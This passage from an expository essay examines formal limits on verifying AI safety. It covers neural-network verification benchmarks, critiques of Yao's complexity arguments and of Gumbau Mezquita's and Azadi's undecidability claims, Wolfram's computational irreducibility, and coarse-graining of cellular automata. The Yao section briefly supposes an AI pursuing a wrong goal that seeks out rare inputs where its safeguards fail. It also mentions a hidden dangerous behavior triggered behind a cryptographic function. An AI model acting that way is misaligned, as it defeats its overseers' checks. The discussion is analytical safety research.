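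The theorem is about the hardest networks, and a given network may be easier to verify because few of its units change mode. Fewer units usually change mode over a smaller region. The difficulty also depends on the network's weights, not only on its behavior. Some of the competition's test networks come from Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more units that change mode, which makes the same property harder to prove. Developers can therefore train networks to be easy to verify. They can also use a sound but incomplete check, such as carrying a range of possible values through each layer, which takes little longer than running the network.

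### What verifiers can handle now

Katz and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks, each with 300 units, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, the organizers allowed about two minutes per check.

The networks in that competition range from about a hundred parameters (weights and other trained numbers) to 138 million. These are some of the tasks that Ladner and colleagues describe:

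| Task | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | In specified situations, the advice obeys a given rule |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | The certificate's two conditions hold in every allowed state |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the right label |
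| Image classification by a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny changes to the pixels leave the label unchanged |
| Image generation | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | The generated image shows a vehicle at about the requested distance |
| Image classification (VGG-16) | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | Small changes to one or more pixels leave the label unchanged |

The table lists the tasks the organizers set, including any that no tool completed. A tool that runs out of time on a task scores nothing. A better indication of success is a test of α,β-CROWN, the winning tool, on six image classifiers that developers had trained to be verifiable. The tool had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions and ran out of time on 2,994, or 5 percent. The timeout rate ranged from 1.3 to 14.3 percent across the networks.

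Making the networks verifiable reduced their accuracy. One of them labeled 83.5 percent of a standard set of small images correctly, and the tool could prove that 66.0 percent of the images kept the correct label when each pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures fell to about 57 and 35 percent.

All these properties require the output to satisfy stated inequalities whenever the input lies within stated ranges. The ranges are often tiny, and in one task the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimeter. Proofs that cover every allowed input exist mainly for networks with only a few inputs. The transformers in the competition have two or three layers, and their designers replaced a standard component to make them easier to verify.

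The sentence task comes closest to language models, but the network being verified is a small classifier with 128 hidden units. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The proof covers neither that step nor a new paraphrase whose numbers fall outside the box.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the largest network in the table. But size may not be the main obstacle, because nobody knows how to write "a request for help with a weapon" as ranges of numbers, and so even a faster verifier would have no property to prove.

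Finite precision also complicates verification. Proofs that a network is safe often assume that it computes with exact real numbers, as Siegelmann and Sontag did to make networks powerful. But the network people run rounds its results, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and the order of operations. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that an input very close to a property's boundary may therefore count as a violation on one system and not on another. They fix one software version to make their verification results repeatable.

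### Yao's complexity threshold

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) bases a general argument about AI safety on worst-case hardness. Yao defines a system's error rate as the share of inputs on which it behaves unsafely. For a system with *m*-bit inputs, Yao proves that deciding whether the error rate is within a tolerance *ε* is coNP-complete whenever *ε* is below 2⁻ᵐ. A "no" answer to a coNP problem is easy to confirm, as a "yes" answer is for an NP problem. The proof turns a logical formula into a system that is safe exactly on the inputs that make the formula true. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for every input, which is hard to determine in general.

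There are 2ᵐ possible inputs, so a tolerance below 2⁻ᵐ permits no failures at all. One failure in a billion is below 2⁻ᵐ only if *m* is 29 or less, and 29 bits allow about 540 million inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all. For longer inputs, the tolerance is above 2⁻ᵐ and the proof no longer applies. This contradicts Yao's claim that a realistic requirement, such as one failure in a billion, "falls squarely within this intractable region" for any sufficiently complex system. Longer inputs can instead be tested at random. Three billion tests without a failure would show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, at least for inputs like those in the tests. That is a lot of tests, but the number does not grow with *m*.

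Yao also states, without proof, a sharp threshold *τ* = ⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + 2, where the brackets mean rounding up. Yao claims that verification is tractable when *m* is below *τ* and as hard as breaking a cryptographic function from *τ* upward. If *d* is the number of parameters, as it is elsewhere in the paper, a network with a million parameters has a threshold of 22. But there are only about 4.2 million 22-bit inputs, and one computer can run a network of that size on all of them. In general there are fewer than 8*d* inputs at the threshold, so exhaustive testing is still tractable there and the difficulty does not jump.

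Other parts of the paper have similar problems. Yao defines *m* as a number of inputs but uses it in the proof as a number of bits, which makes the system exponentially more expressive than the definition requires. In another proof, Yao hides a dangerous behavior behind a cryptographic function and argues that finding it would take exponential effort. But the behavior appears on about half of all inputs, so the chance that 20 random tests would all miss it is less than one in a million. This objection wouldn't apply if very few inputs triggered the behavior.

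Yao tries to extend the impossibility results from perfect safety to any small tolerance by arguing that if perfectly safe systems make up a zero share of all systems, then so do nearly safe ones. The proof assumes that every system that meets a loose tolerance also meets a stricter one, when the reverse is true. Yao's simulation doesn't fit the conclusion either, since 186 of the 50,000 randomly chosen simple systems (0.372 percent) had a hazard probability below the chosen limit of 1 percent.

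Yao has a more persuasive reason for focusing on worst cases. A capable system that pursues the wrong goal may seek out the rare situations in which its safeguards fail, so a low average failure rate is not very reassuring. This justifies concern about the worst input to a given network, but coNP-hardness is about the networks that are hardest to check. A developer can demand a guarantee for every input and still choose a network for which that guarantee is easy to prove.

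### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and a machine of fixed size

Gumbau Mezquita tries to show that undecidability remains even when systems are finite, using a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. Sentences in first-order logic describe how objects are related, and Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such sentence, whether it is true of all finite collections of objects.

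The proof describes a Turing machine's run as a grid, with time in one direction and positions on the tape in the other. A sentence states the machine's rules and that the machine halts. A run fits on a finite grid only if it ends, so some finite grid makes the sentence true exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that could always determine whether such a grid exists would therefore solve the halting problem. The problem is undecidable because the grid can be any finite size. With a limit of *N* cells, an algorithm could find the answer by trying every grid.

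So the theorem has no bearing on one machine of fixed size, and Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can settle the question for any single finite structure. He argues that this isn't enough for a system that modifies itself, because the guarantee has to hold for whatever configuration comes next. But rewriting its own code doesn't give a machine more memory. However often a system with 10¹⁵ bits of storage changes its weights, it will still be in one of the same 2^(10¹⁵) states. It could add states by acquiring more hardware, but any cap on that hardware would keep the number finite. Even with no cap, some designs have proofs that work at every size. For example, a final step that keeps an output between 0 and 1 does so however large the rest of the network becomes.

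For a fixed machine, Gumbau Mezquita argues instead that checking whether it meets a specification is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. This describes how the computation grows as specifications become longer and more complicated, not how much is needed to check one property of one network. He also infers that some specifications have no checking procedure faster than exponential, assuming that PSPACE contains intractable problems. But that assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures, so there could still be procedures that are slower than polynomial but faster than exponential.

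He then uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can tell in advance, for every program, whether it will stay safe through its next modification. The proof again covers programs with unlimited memory. He accepts that a system could pause after each change while someone checks the new version, though this would cause delays. Developers who keep a model's weights fixed between releases can already make such checks.

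Gumbau Mezquita's result about testing applies to finite networks as well. If a tester approves any system that behaves correctly on a limited set of inputs, someone who knows the set can build a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others. Even a trillion tests would leave almost all of the 10^4,699 possible prompts unexamined. He also claims that any verifier that finishes must inspect only a limited part of a system's behavior. That is true of a verifier that only examines outputs, but verifiers for networks like ACAS Xu read the weights. Five 32-bit inputs allow up to about 10⁴⁸ combinations, and these tools can prove a property for whole ranges of them without running the network on each one.

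## What is computational irreducibility, and has it been shown for neural networks?

Computational irreducibility concerns how much computation it takes to predict a single process whose rules and starting point are completely known, whereas Rice's theorem limits what anyone can decide about programs in general. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram calls a process irreducible if nobody can predict its behavior "except by going through almost as many steps of computation" as the process itself.

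Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is an endless row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. All the cells update at once, and each cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns a new value to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

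Matthew Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, states rule 110 in a single sentence. A 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbors are 1. All other cells stay the same. A single 1 surrounded by 0s develops like this:

```
Step 0         1
Step 1        11
Step 2       111
Step 3      1101
Step 4     11111
Step 5    110001
Step 6   1110011
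Step 7  11010111
```

At step 2, for example, the middle 1 has a 1 on each side, so it becomes 0 at step 3. Anyone can continue by hand, but there is no obvious way to find row 1,000 without computing the rows before it.

Rule 90 does have a shortcut. Under this rule, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbors is 1, and 0 otherwise. When the number of steps is a power of two, each cell depends on only two cells of the starting row. So if the starting row has a single 1, we can work out the row after 1,024 steps without computing the rows in between. It contains exactly two 1s, one 1,024 cells to the left of the original and the other 1,024 cells to the right.

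### What researchers have proved about rule 110

Cook proved that rule 110 is universal: it can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting row. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) divides the proof into two parts. The first part shows that some cyclic tag system can simulate a universal Turing machine. A cyclic tag system repeatedly deletes the first symbol of a string and, if that symbol was a 1, appends the next item from a repeating list to the string. The second part shows that rule 110 can simulate such a system, using patterns that travel along the row and collide.

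Because rule 110 is universal, some questions about it are undecidable. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) gives the example of whether a traveling pattern called F will ever appear. But universality doesn't determine how much computation it takes to predict a fixed number of steps. Researchers originally assumed that rule 110 needed exponentially many steps to simulate a Turing machine. If so, most of those steps might have been easy to skip.

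*P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (Neary and Woods, 2006) proved that rule 110 can simulate a Turing machine with only a polynomial increase in the number of steps, and that predicting *t* steps of rule 110 is therefore P-complete. P-complete problems are the hardest tractable problems to speed up by using many processors. If a parallel computer could solve one of them in time that grew only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size, every tractable problem could be solved that way. Most researchers doubt this is possible, but nobody has proved that it isn't.

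If a row starts with a single 1, finding the value of one cell after a trillion steps of rule 90 takes only about 40 operations, the number of binary digits in a trillion. No method can achieve this exponential speedup for rule 110 on every starting row. Neary and Woods's simulation would let such a method predict every Turing machine exponentially faster than running it, which the time-hierarchy theorem rules out.

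Smaller shortcuts remain possible. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) overlooks them when it concludes from rule 110's universality that prediction requires simulating every step "without shortcuts". *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) describes cellular automata that are P-complete to predict but designed to waste time. One of them takes *n*³ steps to simulate *n* steps of a Turing machine, so simulating a thousand steps takes a billion. Someone who knew this could skip most of the work by running the Turing machine directly, at least for starting rows that properly encode the machine.

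All these results are also worst-case results. The proofs use starting rows that contain carefully arranged programs, so they don't show that a simple or random row is hard to predict.

### Wolfram's conjecture

Wolfram believes irreducibility is far more common than these proofs establish. He bases this on the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost any process whose behavior is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as those of any other process. If this is true, complicated behavior usually indicates irreducibility. Wolfram concludes in *A New Kind of Science* that there can be "no easy theory for almost any behavior that seems to us complex".

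The principle is a conjecture. Rule 110 supports it, since few people would have expected so simple a rule to be universal, but one example can't establish a claim about almost all processes. Wolfram sometimes hedges, writing that one of his illustrated automata "appears" to be irreducible and that he "suspects" the same of human thought.

Behavior that looks random or complicated can still be easy to predict. If rule 90 starts from a random row, later rows look random too, but the shortcut works just as well. Rule 110 looks complicated for a long time when it starts from a single 1, but Wolfram found that after 2,780 steps it settles into behavior that repeats every 240 steps, so later rows are easy to predict.

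### Why "no shortcut" is hard to define and harder to prove

Under a literal reading of Wolfram's definition, no cellular automaton would be irreducible. A cell's value after two steps of rule 110 depends on five neighboring cells, which have only 32 possible combinations. With a table of the 32 results, anyone could skip every other row, but few people would count this as a real shortcut. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) looked for a more robust definition in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*.

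They first considered the length of the shortest program that produces a given row. This measure fails because an automaton that adds a black cell at each end passes the test, although it is easy to predict. They then considered how long the shortest program takes to run. This measure fails for processes whose result at each step is a yes or a no, since a very short program can print either answer at once. It also allows a different program for each row, whereas prediction requires one program that works for every row.

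Their final definition compares programs with the fastest step-by-step simulation, which takes time *T*(*n*) to reach row *n*, or *T*(*n*)/*n* per row on average. The automaton is irreducible if every program that computes any row *n* must produce intermediate data *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and so on, from which one fixed program can quickly recover rows 1, 2, 3 and so on. "Quickly" means in a time that becomes negligible compared with *T*(*n*)/*n* as *n* grows. Any program that predicts row *n* must therefore go through nearly the same steps as the automaton.

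Zwirn and Delahaye proved that no program can then be faster than the fastest step-by-step simulation by more than a constant factor. Any program that predicts the rows can be turned into a step-by-step simulation by pausing it whenever it produces some *r*ᵢ and recovering row *i*. The pauses add almost nothing to the running time. Since the resulting simulation can't be faster than the fastest one, the original program can't be much faster either.

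The 32-entry table is a problem even for this definition, because recovering a skipped row takes about as long as an average step. Zwirn (2023) solves this in *Explaining Emergence* by allowing recovery to take any fixed multiple of the average step time. He states the same theorem for this version, but it needs a different proof because the pauses could now take as long as the simulation.

Nobody has proved that any function meets the definition, and Zwirn describes the existence of irreducible functions as an open mathematical problem. A proof would have to rule out a shortcut by any possible program, including programs that use methods nobody has thought of yet. The time-hierarchy theorem avoids this difficulty only for programs built to output something different from what their predictor outputs.

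Some of the candidates for irreducibility that Zwirn and Delahaye proposed also look doubtful. One is the function 2ⁿ, written in base ten. Repeated doubling from 2 goes through every smaller power on the way to 2¹⁰²⁴, but squaring 2 ten times gives the same answer. With fast multiplication, repeated squaring takes far less work than doubling when *n* is large. Another is rule 110, which they studied only from a single 1, where it eventually becomes regular. Other starting rows might still make it irreducible.

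Zwirn and Delahaye note that irreducibility, like undecidability, makes sense only for an infinite family of cases. For any one finished computation, the fastest program just prints the answer. A network that performs a fixed number of operations on inputs of a fixed size has no endless series of steps to predict, so the formal definition doesn't apply.

### Wolfram's minimal learning systems

Wolfram applied irreducibility to learning in his August 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* He first trained an ordinary neural network of about 100 parameters on a function that jumps between 0 and 1. A "mesh" network, in which each unit receives input from at most two others, could learn the same function.

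He then replaced the adjustable weights with discrete choices. His main model is a rule array, a grid in which each cell at each step follows one of two fixed rules. The choice of rule at each place is the equivalent of a weight. To train the array, he changed one choice at random and kept the change unless it made the result worse. He called these changes mutations, and he trained several other systems in the same way:

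| System | What one mutation changes | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-color cellular automaton | One of the rule's 27 entries | Grow a pattern from one cell that dies after exactly 40 steps | Different runs found different solutions |
| Rule array using rules 4 and 146 | The rule at one place | Grow a pattern that lasts exactly 50 steps | Different runs found different solutions |
| Rule array using the logical operations AND and XOR | The operation at one place | Grow a pattern that lasts exactly 30 steps | One run took 1,705 mutations, of which 780 contributed to the result |
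| Rule array with numbers coded as positions | The rule at one place | Compute the jumping function | Almost always accurate, after 50,000 mutations in one run |
| Network in which each unit takes a majority vote | Whether one connection reverses its signal | Compute the jumping function | Learned completely in 1,000 mutations |
| Simplified transformer | Any component | Continue a curve | Continued a sine wave but not a more complicated curve |

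Wolfram then drew what happened inside the trained systems. Most of the pictures looked complicated and showed no recognizable mechanism. He concluded that training searches through the complicated behavior that simple programs naturally produce and selects behavior that happens to perform the task, rather than constructing a mechanism. He expects this behavior to be irreducible, an inference that depends on the Principle of Computational Equivalence, but he offers no proof and doesn't report looking for shortcuts.

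Some of his own results weaken it. For the 50-step task, he could build a simple solution by putting a single instance of the second rule in the right place, although random mutation didn't normally find it. He also tried testing every possible mutation and always making the best one, on the task of making a pattern last a chosen time. Starting from a uniform array, this method found what he calls a very "mechanical" solution. So the solutions look complicated partly because of how they were found. Developers train real networks by a form of steepest descent, which is closer to choosing the best mutation than to mutating at random. But on the jumping function, steepest descent usually got stuck.

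The behavior Wolfram selected for is easy to predict, even when the array's inner workings look chaotic. Anyone who knows that an array passed the 50-step test can predict that its pattern will die after 50 steps if it starts from the same cell.

Wolfram took one array that had learned the jumping function and ran it on every possible starting row, including rows unlike its training examples. The most common result was a blank row. The next most common were the two correct values, 0 and 1, and then both values at once. Small changes to the starting row could change the result, and he found no simple description of which changes would. This is good evidence that a system can behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs, whether or not its computation has a shortcut.

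### Guarantees against power

Wolfram concludes from these experiments that we must make a system reducible if we want to know in advance, and broadly guarantee, what it will do, but that a reducible system can't make the fullest use of computation. Ball repeats this trade-off in his essay for policymakers. Wolfram thinks that requiring machine learning to be understandable would probably prevent the successes it has had.

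His clearest comparison shows a smaller drawback to making a system understandable. He trained rule arrays to compute various logical functions of three inputs, and also built arrays for two such functions by hand from formulas. The hand-built arrays were considerably larger than the ones training tends to find, but a reader could follow how they worked. They computed the same functions as the less readable arrays, so making them understandable required more space but didn't reduce what they could compute. However, a function of three yes-or-no inputs has only eight cases, and the extra size might become prohibitive for a language model.

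The trade-off also leaves out partial guarantees. A system can perform an irreducible computation and still have some predictable properties, as Melo and colleagues' output filter shows, and Wolfram holds that every irreducible process contains "pockets" of reducibility. Irreducibility rules out a computational shortcut to guaranteeing everything about a system, but a developer may need to guarantee only a few things.

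### Machines that almost add one

In July 2026 Wolfram returned to the subject with *Towards a Theory of Bugs*. He studied small Turing machines that receive a number *n* in binary and appear to compute *n* + 1. One three-state machine gives the right answer for every input from 0 to 6, but for 7 it gives 9 instead of 8. Another is correct up to 14, but for 15 it gives 20 instead of 16.

Machines with more states can give more correct answers before their first error. There are about 4 billion machines with four states, and more than 9 million of them compute *n* + 1. One of the others is correct up to 62, but for 63 it gives 72 instead of 64. The latest first error is at 3 for machines with two states, 15 for three states and 63 for four.

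The machine that fails at 7 is easy to predict once someone has studied it, although Wolfram attributes such surprises to irreducibility. It fails whenever the binary form of *n* ends in 111, which happens for one number in eight. In those cases, the machine makes extra movements on its way back along the tape and writes wrong digits. Wolfram gives a formula for the size of the error. So the machine's output can be predicted for every input without running it, and it surprised its observer only because he had tested too few inputs.

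Random testing can also make the errors easier to find. Someone who tests the inputs in order from 0 won't find the first machine's error until input 7, but 100 random tests on large numbers would have less than a two-in-a-million chance of all missing it. Random tests are much less effective against rarer errors, and Wolfram argues that an error can be as rare as one can imagine.

He also proves that some machines have no errors. Seventeen two-state machines correctly compute *n* + 1, and they fall into three classes. He uses mathematical induction to prove that an example from each class works for every *n*. He could produce such proofs for three-state machines too, but he expects the proofs to become arbitrarily long as the machines grow.

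A cellular automaton in the same essay shows that complicated behavior can still satisfy a guarantee. The automaton is meant to turn a block of *n* colored cells into a block of 2*n*. Its pattern looks irregular, and the time it takes to settle seems to vary randomly. But Wolfram noticed that the pattern has a white border that either stays still or moves inward, so the pattern can't spread. The rules inside the border also prevent the pattern from dying out, so the border must keep moving until the process ends. He concluded that the automaton correctly doubles every input. He found no such argument for a similar automaton and could report only that it had worked for every input up to 100,000.

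### Is a predictable program worth running?

Wolfram supports the trade-off with a more general argument. If we could completely foresee what a program will do, he asks, "what's the point of running it?" We could just write down the answer. So a program worth running must do something we can't foresee, and the Principle of Computational Equivalence suggests that it will then do a great deal we can't foresee.

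A sorting program is a counterexample. Before it runs on a list of a million names, we know the output will be in alphabetical order and contain the same names as the input. A programmer can prove this for every possible list. But we don't know from the proof which name will be in position 500,000, so the program is still worth running.

Wolfram's argument works only if foreseeing a program's behavior means knowing its exact output. But we can often rule out bugs, which are failures to meet a specification, without knowing the output. Sorting programs can be proved correct, and computers sort constantly, which counts against his claim that a complete proof of correctness is essentially incompatible with a program doing anything "computationally significant". Elsewhere in the essay, he takes the more defensible position that a particular property may be provable even when the program's whole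 behavior is irreducible.

His argument is stronger when applied to language models, but only because people can't specify the correct results mathematically, so they have no property like "in alphabetical order" to prove.

### What irreducibility would mean for a real network

Wolfram compares trained neural networks to trained wild animals. A network's training may succeed, but he thinks an irreducible computation could always "spurt out" and produce behavior that nobody expected. He says realistic networks will basically work like his small systems, but he doesn't test this on a large network. Nobody has proved that any function is irreducible, including those computed by neural networks.

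Even if neural networks were computationally irreducible, it would matter very little for a single forward pass, because a pass takes so little compute. To find out how a model will respond to a particular prompt, a developer can run a copy in a closed test environment and read the response before anyone acts on it.

A single pass is also unlikely to contain a long irreducible process, given the limits that Merrill and Sabharwal found. If P-complete problems can't be solved efficiently in parallel, then one pass can't predict rule 110 over many steps, and a model would have to write intermediate tokens to do so.

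A smaller computation can often approximate a large network's behavior. Developers routinely train smaller networks to imitate larger ones, and the smaller network reproduces much of what the larger one does. This doesn't give exact predictions, and the imitation may fail on the unusual inputs that matter for safety. But it counts against the idea that nobody can learn much about a network's output without running its full computation.

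The larger difficulty is that there are too many possible prompts to run, even if a shortcut made every forward pass a million times faster. Irreducibility does not explain this, because it concerns the work needed to follow one process from one starting point. A proof about all inputs would avoid the need to run each one, and Wolfram's doubling automaton shows that irreducibility doesn't rule out such a proof.

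Irreducibility matters more for an AI agent that works for days. Each action changes what the agent sees next, and a small early difference may lead to a very different result. If this process has no shortcut, a developer who wants the exact outcome must simulate days of work. The simulation also requires knowing what users will type, what websites will contain and what other programs will do. The developer doesn't have this information in advance, so they couldn't predict the exact outcome even if the agent were reducible.

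### Does autonomy imply undecidability?

The preprint *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (Azadi, 2025) makes a stronger claim about agents. It argues that some questions about the future behavior of any truly autonomous system must be undecidable, and that this undecidability makes the system irreducible. If this were right, developers could not make an agent autonomous without also making it unpredictable.

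Azadi calls an agent autonomous if it has internal states that don't depend only on its current input, chooses actions partly based on those states, and can read from and write to its environment. He argues that an autonomous agent with arbitrary goals is Turing-complete, because its internal states can represent those of a universal Turing machine and its environment can serve as the tape.

This shows that some autonomous agents could simulate a universal machine, but not that all of them can. A thermostat that stores whether the heating is on meets all three conditions. It turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21, and between those temperatures its action depends on the stored state. It is not Turing-complete, and its behavior is easy to predict. Requiring the agent to achieve *arbitrary* goals excludes the thermostat, but this comes close to assuming the conclusion.

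The step from undecidability to irreducibility also fails. Azadi says that the question about the agent's future is undecidable for some starting states. But each starting state gives a single yes-or-no question, which is always decidable, so there are no such states. He then argues that a shortcut to the agent's state at any given time would help to decide whether it *ever* reaches some state. That doesn't follow, since even with a very fast shortcut, one might still have to check infinitely many points in time. For example, a program that pauses for a million steps after each useful one has an obvious shortcut, which is to skip the pauses, yet the question of whether it ever halts can be just as undecidable as it would be without the pauses.

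Only processes that finish almost immediately can meet Azadi's definition of irreducibility. The definition requires the shortest program that produces a process's output from its input to be about as long as the process's running time. But the process's own program already produces that output, and its length stays the same however long it runs, so a ten-line program that runs for a year doesn't qualify. Azadi also cites rule 110 as an established example of irreducibility, although Cook proved only that it is universal.

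Azadi acknowledges that his framework often assumes unlimited computational resources. He also excludes AI from his conclusion and says artificial systems can't have genuine agency, however complex they become. He recommends making them safe through external controls and "rigorous verification of their algorithmic behavior", which is possible only if people can establish something about that behavior in advance.

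## Can coarse features be predicted when details cannot?

Nobody can follow every molecule of air in a room, but the gas law relates the air's pressure, volume and temperature in a single equation. Physicists call it coarse-graining when they describe a system by a few large-scale variables and leave out the detail. This suggests a reply to the argument from irreducibility, that a process with no shortcut to its exact state may still obey a simple law at a larger scale. Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, uses the gas law to argue that Wolfram's message is misleading, because unpredictability depends on the level of description.

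The gas law doesn't settle the question, because nobody has shown that the motion of the molecules is irreducible. Cellular automata allow a cleaner test. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, note that the pessimistic conclusion depends on requiring infinitely precise predictions, while scientists usually want much less precision. They looked for simple large-scale laws in all 256 of Wolfram's elementary rules.

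### Zooming out from a cellular automaton

Their method divides the row into blocks of *N* cells and replaces each block with a single coarse cell, according to some function *P*. They then look for a new automaton that governs the coarse cells. It must give the same result whether someone runs the original automaton for *N* steps and then zooms out, or zooms out first and runs the new automaton for one step. If *A* is one step of the original and *B* one step of the new automaton, then for every row *x*:

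*P*(*A*ᴺ(*x*)) = *B*(*P*(*x*))

The match must be exact. A coarse cell's next value depends on only three blocks, so a computer can check every combination of three blocks, and the result holds for rows of any length.

Under rule 146, for example, a cell becomes 1 if it and both its neighbors are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbor is 1. The pattern looks random. But if the cells are grouped into blocks of three, and a coarse cell is 1 only when its block is 111, the coarse cells follow rule 128. Under that rule a cell stays 1 only if it and both its neighbors are 1, so solid stretches of 1s shrink from both ends and vanish.

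We can confirm this by hand. Under rule 146, three 1s in a row can arise only from five 1s in a row at the previous step. A run of three or more therefore loses a cell at each end at every step, and no new run of that length can form. If the longest run in the starting row has 21 cells, there will be no run of three from step 10 onward, however irregular the rest of the pattern looks.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer 2006 paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, also tests sensitivity to small changes. They changed a few cells in a row of rule 146 without changing the coarse version of that row. The change spread through the original pattern without limit, but the coarse pattern stayed identical. So a coarse prediction can stay correct even when small errors make the detailed one wrong.

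These are some of the coarse-grainings they found:

| Automaton | Block size | What a coarse cell records | What the coarse cells do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 146 | 3 | Whether all three cells are 1 | Solid runs shrink and vanish (rule 128) |
| Rule 105 | 2 | Whether the two cells are equal | Follow rule 150, which is about as complex |
| Rule 184, a model of one-lane traffic | 2 | How many of the two cells hold a car | Show empty road, flowing traffic and jams |
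| Rule 110 | 5 | Whether the block is 01010 | All become 0 after one step (rule 0) |
| Rule 110 | 6 | Almost everything | Follow a rule with 63 symbols |
| Albert and Culik's universal automaton | 2 | Three kinds of persistent structure | Never change |

### How much the 240 successes show

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, including many that look random or complicated. The 16 exceptions are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and their versions with left and right swapped, 0 and 1 swapped, or both. Rule 154 behaves simply, so failing to coarse-grain a rule does not by itself show that the rule is complex. They didn't know whether the failures had a deeper cause or only resulted from limited computing power.

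Searching for a coarse-graining is hard because the number of candidate functions grows rapidly with block size. With two-valued coarse cells, there are 14 candidates for blocks of two, 65,534 for blocks of four, and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) describes a search that abandons a function as soon as part of it fails. The search covered every pair of elementary rules up to blocks of seven and found 56 new coarse-grainings, but none for the 16 exceptions. Song and Grochow also point out that nobody has a general method for proving that no coarse-graining exists at any block size. A simple large-scale law may therefore exist even if nobody can find it.

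The total of 240 also counts some very uninformative laws. Rule 110 matters most because it is universal. Israeli and Goldenfeld call it irreducible for that reason, although universality does not establish irreducibility under stricter definitions. Its reduction to rule 0 means only that the sequence 01010 never appears after the starting row, which can be confirmed by applying the rule to all 128 possible rows of seven cells. Song and Grochow explain that every reduction to rule 0 means that some block stops occurring. The 63-symbol version of rule 110 has the opposite weakness, since it discards almost nothing.

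Israeli and Goldenfeld concede that the predictable behavior they found in rule 110 is trivial, but later accounts sometimes omit this. For example, *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) reports that rule 110 became "a much simpler predictable system" after coarse-graining, which suggests a far more useful result than the one they found.

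Albert and Culik's automaton is better evidence that a system capable of any computation can have an informative feature that is predictable forever. It has 14 symbols and can imitate any other cellular automaton. Its designers left some entries in its rule table open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled them with an instruction to leave the cell unchanged. They could then describe the automaton with four symbols that never change, which record where certain persistent structures are. However, this example needed a helpful choice of the open entries.

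Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse-graining at a large enough scale. The rule table for large blocks is enormous, but the original short rule generates all of it, so it must be full of regularities. They support this conjecture with numerical experiments but offer no proof. One experiment counted only missing blocks, as in the trivial reduction of rule 110.

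This reasoning gives only limited support for predicting the coarse features of neural networks. An elementary cellular automaton applies the same eight-entry table at every cell, and Israeli and Goldenfeld attribute its large-scale simplicity to how little information that table contains. A trained network has different weights at every unit, and may have billions of weights in total. Training may still produce large-scale regularities, but an argument based on short rules gives no reason to expect them.

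### A complicated pattern that cannot spread

A guarantee doesn't always require a new law for the whole system. Wolfram's doubling automaton is an example. Wolfram argues from the behavior of its border that the pattern always settles. His reasoning, with the intermediate steps filled in, goes as follows:

1. The automaton has three colors, so its table has 27 entries. The entries that apply at the border show that it either stays still or moves inward. The complicated region therefore never gets wider.
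2. A region of limited width has only finitely many arrangements. If the border stopped for good while the interior kept changing, the interior would eventually repeat an arrangement and then cycle forever. The pattern would never settle.
3. The border can stop for good only if the interior becomes blank.
4. Only two colors occur in the interior, so eight entries of the table apply there. Those eight entries are the elementary rule 122. Under rule 122, a 0 with at least one 1 beside it always becomes 1. So a row that contains both 0s and 1s never leads to a blank row.
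5. The border therefore keeps moving inward until it has consumed the complicated region, and the pattern settles.

These steps depend on a few table entries and a count of possible arrangements, and they apply to every input size. None of them requires working out what the interior looks like at step 1,000.

The fourth step has an exception that Wolfram does not discuss. Rule 122 turns a row of all 1s into a row of 0s. A complete proof would have to show that the interior never fills with 1s, or that the cells beside the border keep it from going blank if it does. The conclusion that the pattern can't spread depends only on the first step, so this exception does not affect it.

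The argument also leaves a lot unpredicted, including how long the pattern takes to settle. Wolfram measured this at about 9*n* steps for an input of size *n*, with fluctuations that look random. Someone who needs the exact time would still have to run the automaton, unless there is a shortcut for computing the interior. There may be one, since rule 122 imitates the easily predicted rule 90 whenever identical cells come in pairs. The example therefore doesn't establish that the interior is irreducible.

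### Conserved quantities

Physicists obtain similar guarantees from quantities that never change. Take a weight of mass *m* on a frictionless spring of stiffness *k*. If *x* is its distance from the resting point, *v* its velocity and *a* its acceleration, then *ma* = −*kx*. Its energy is:

*E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*²

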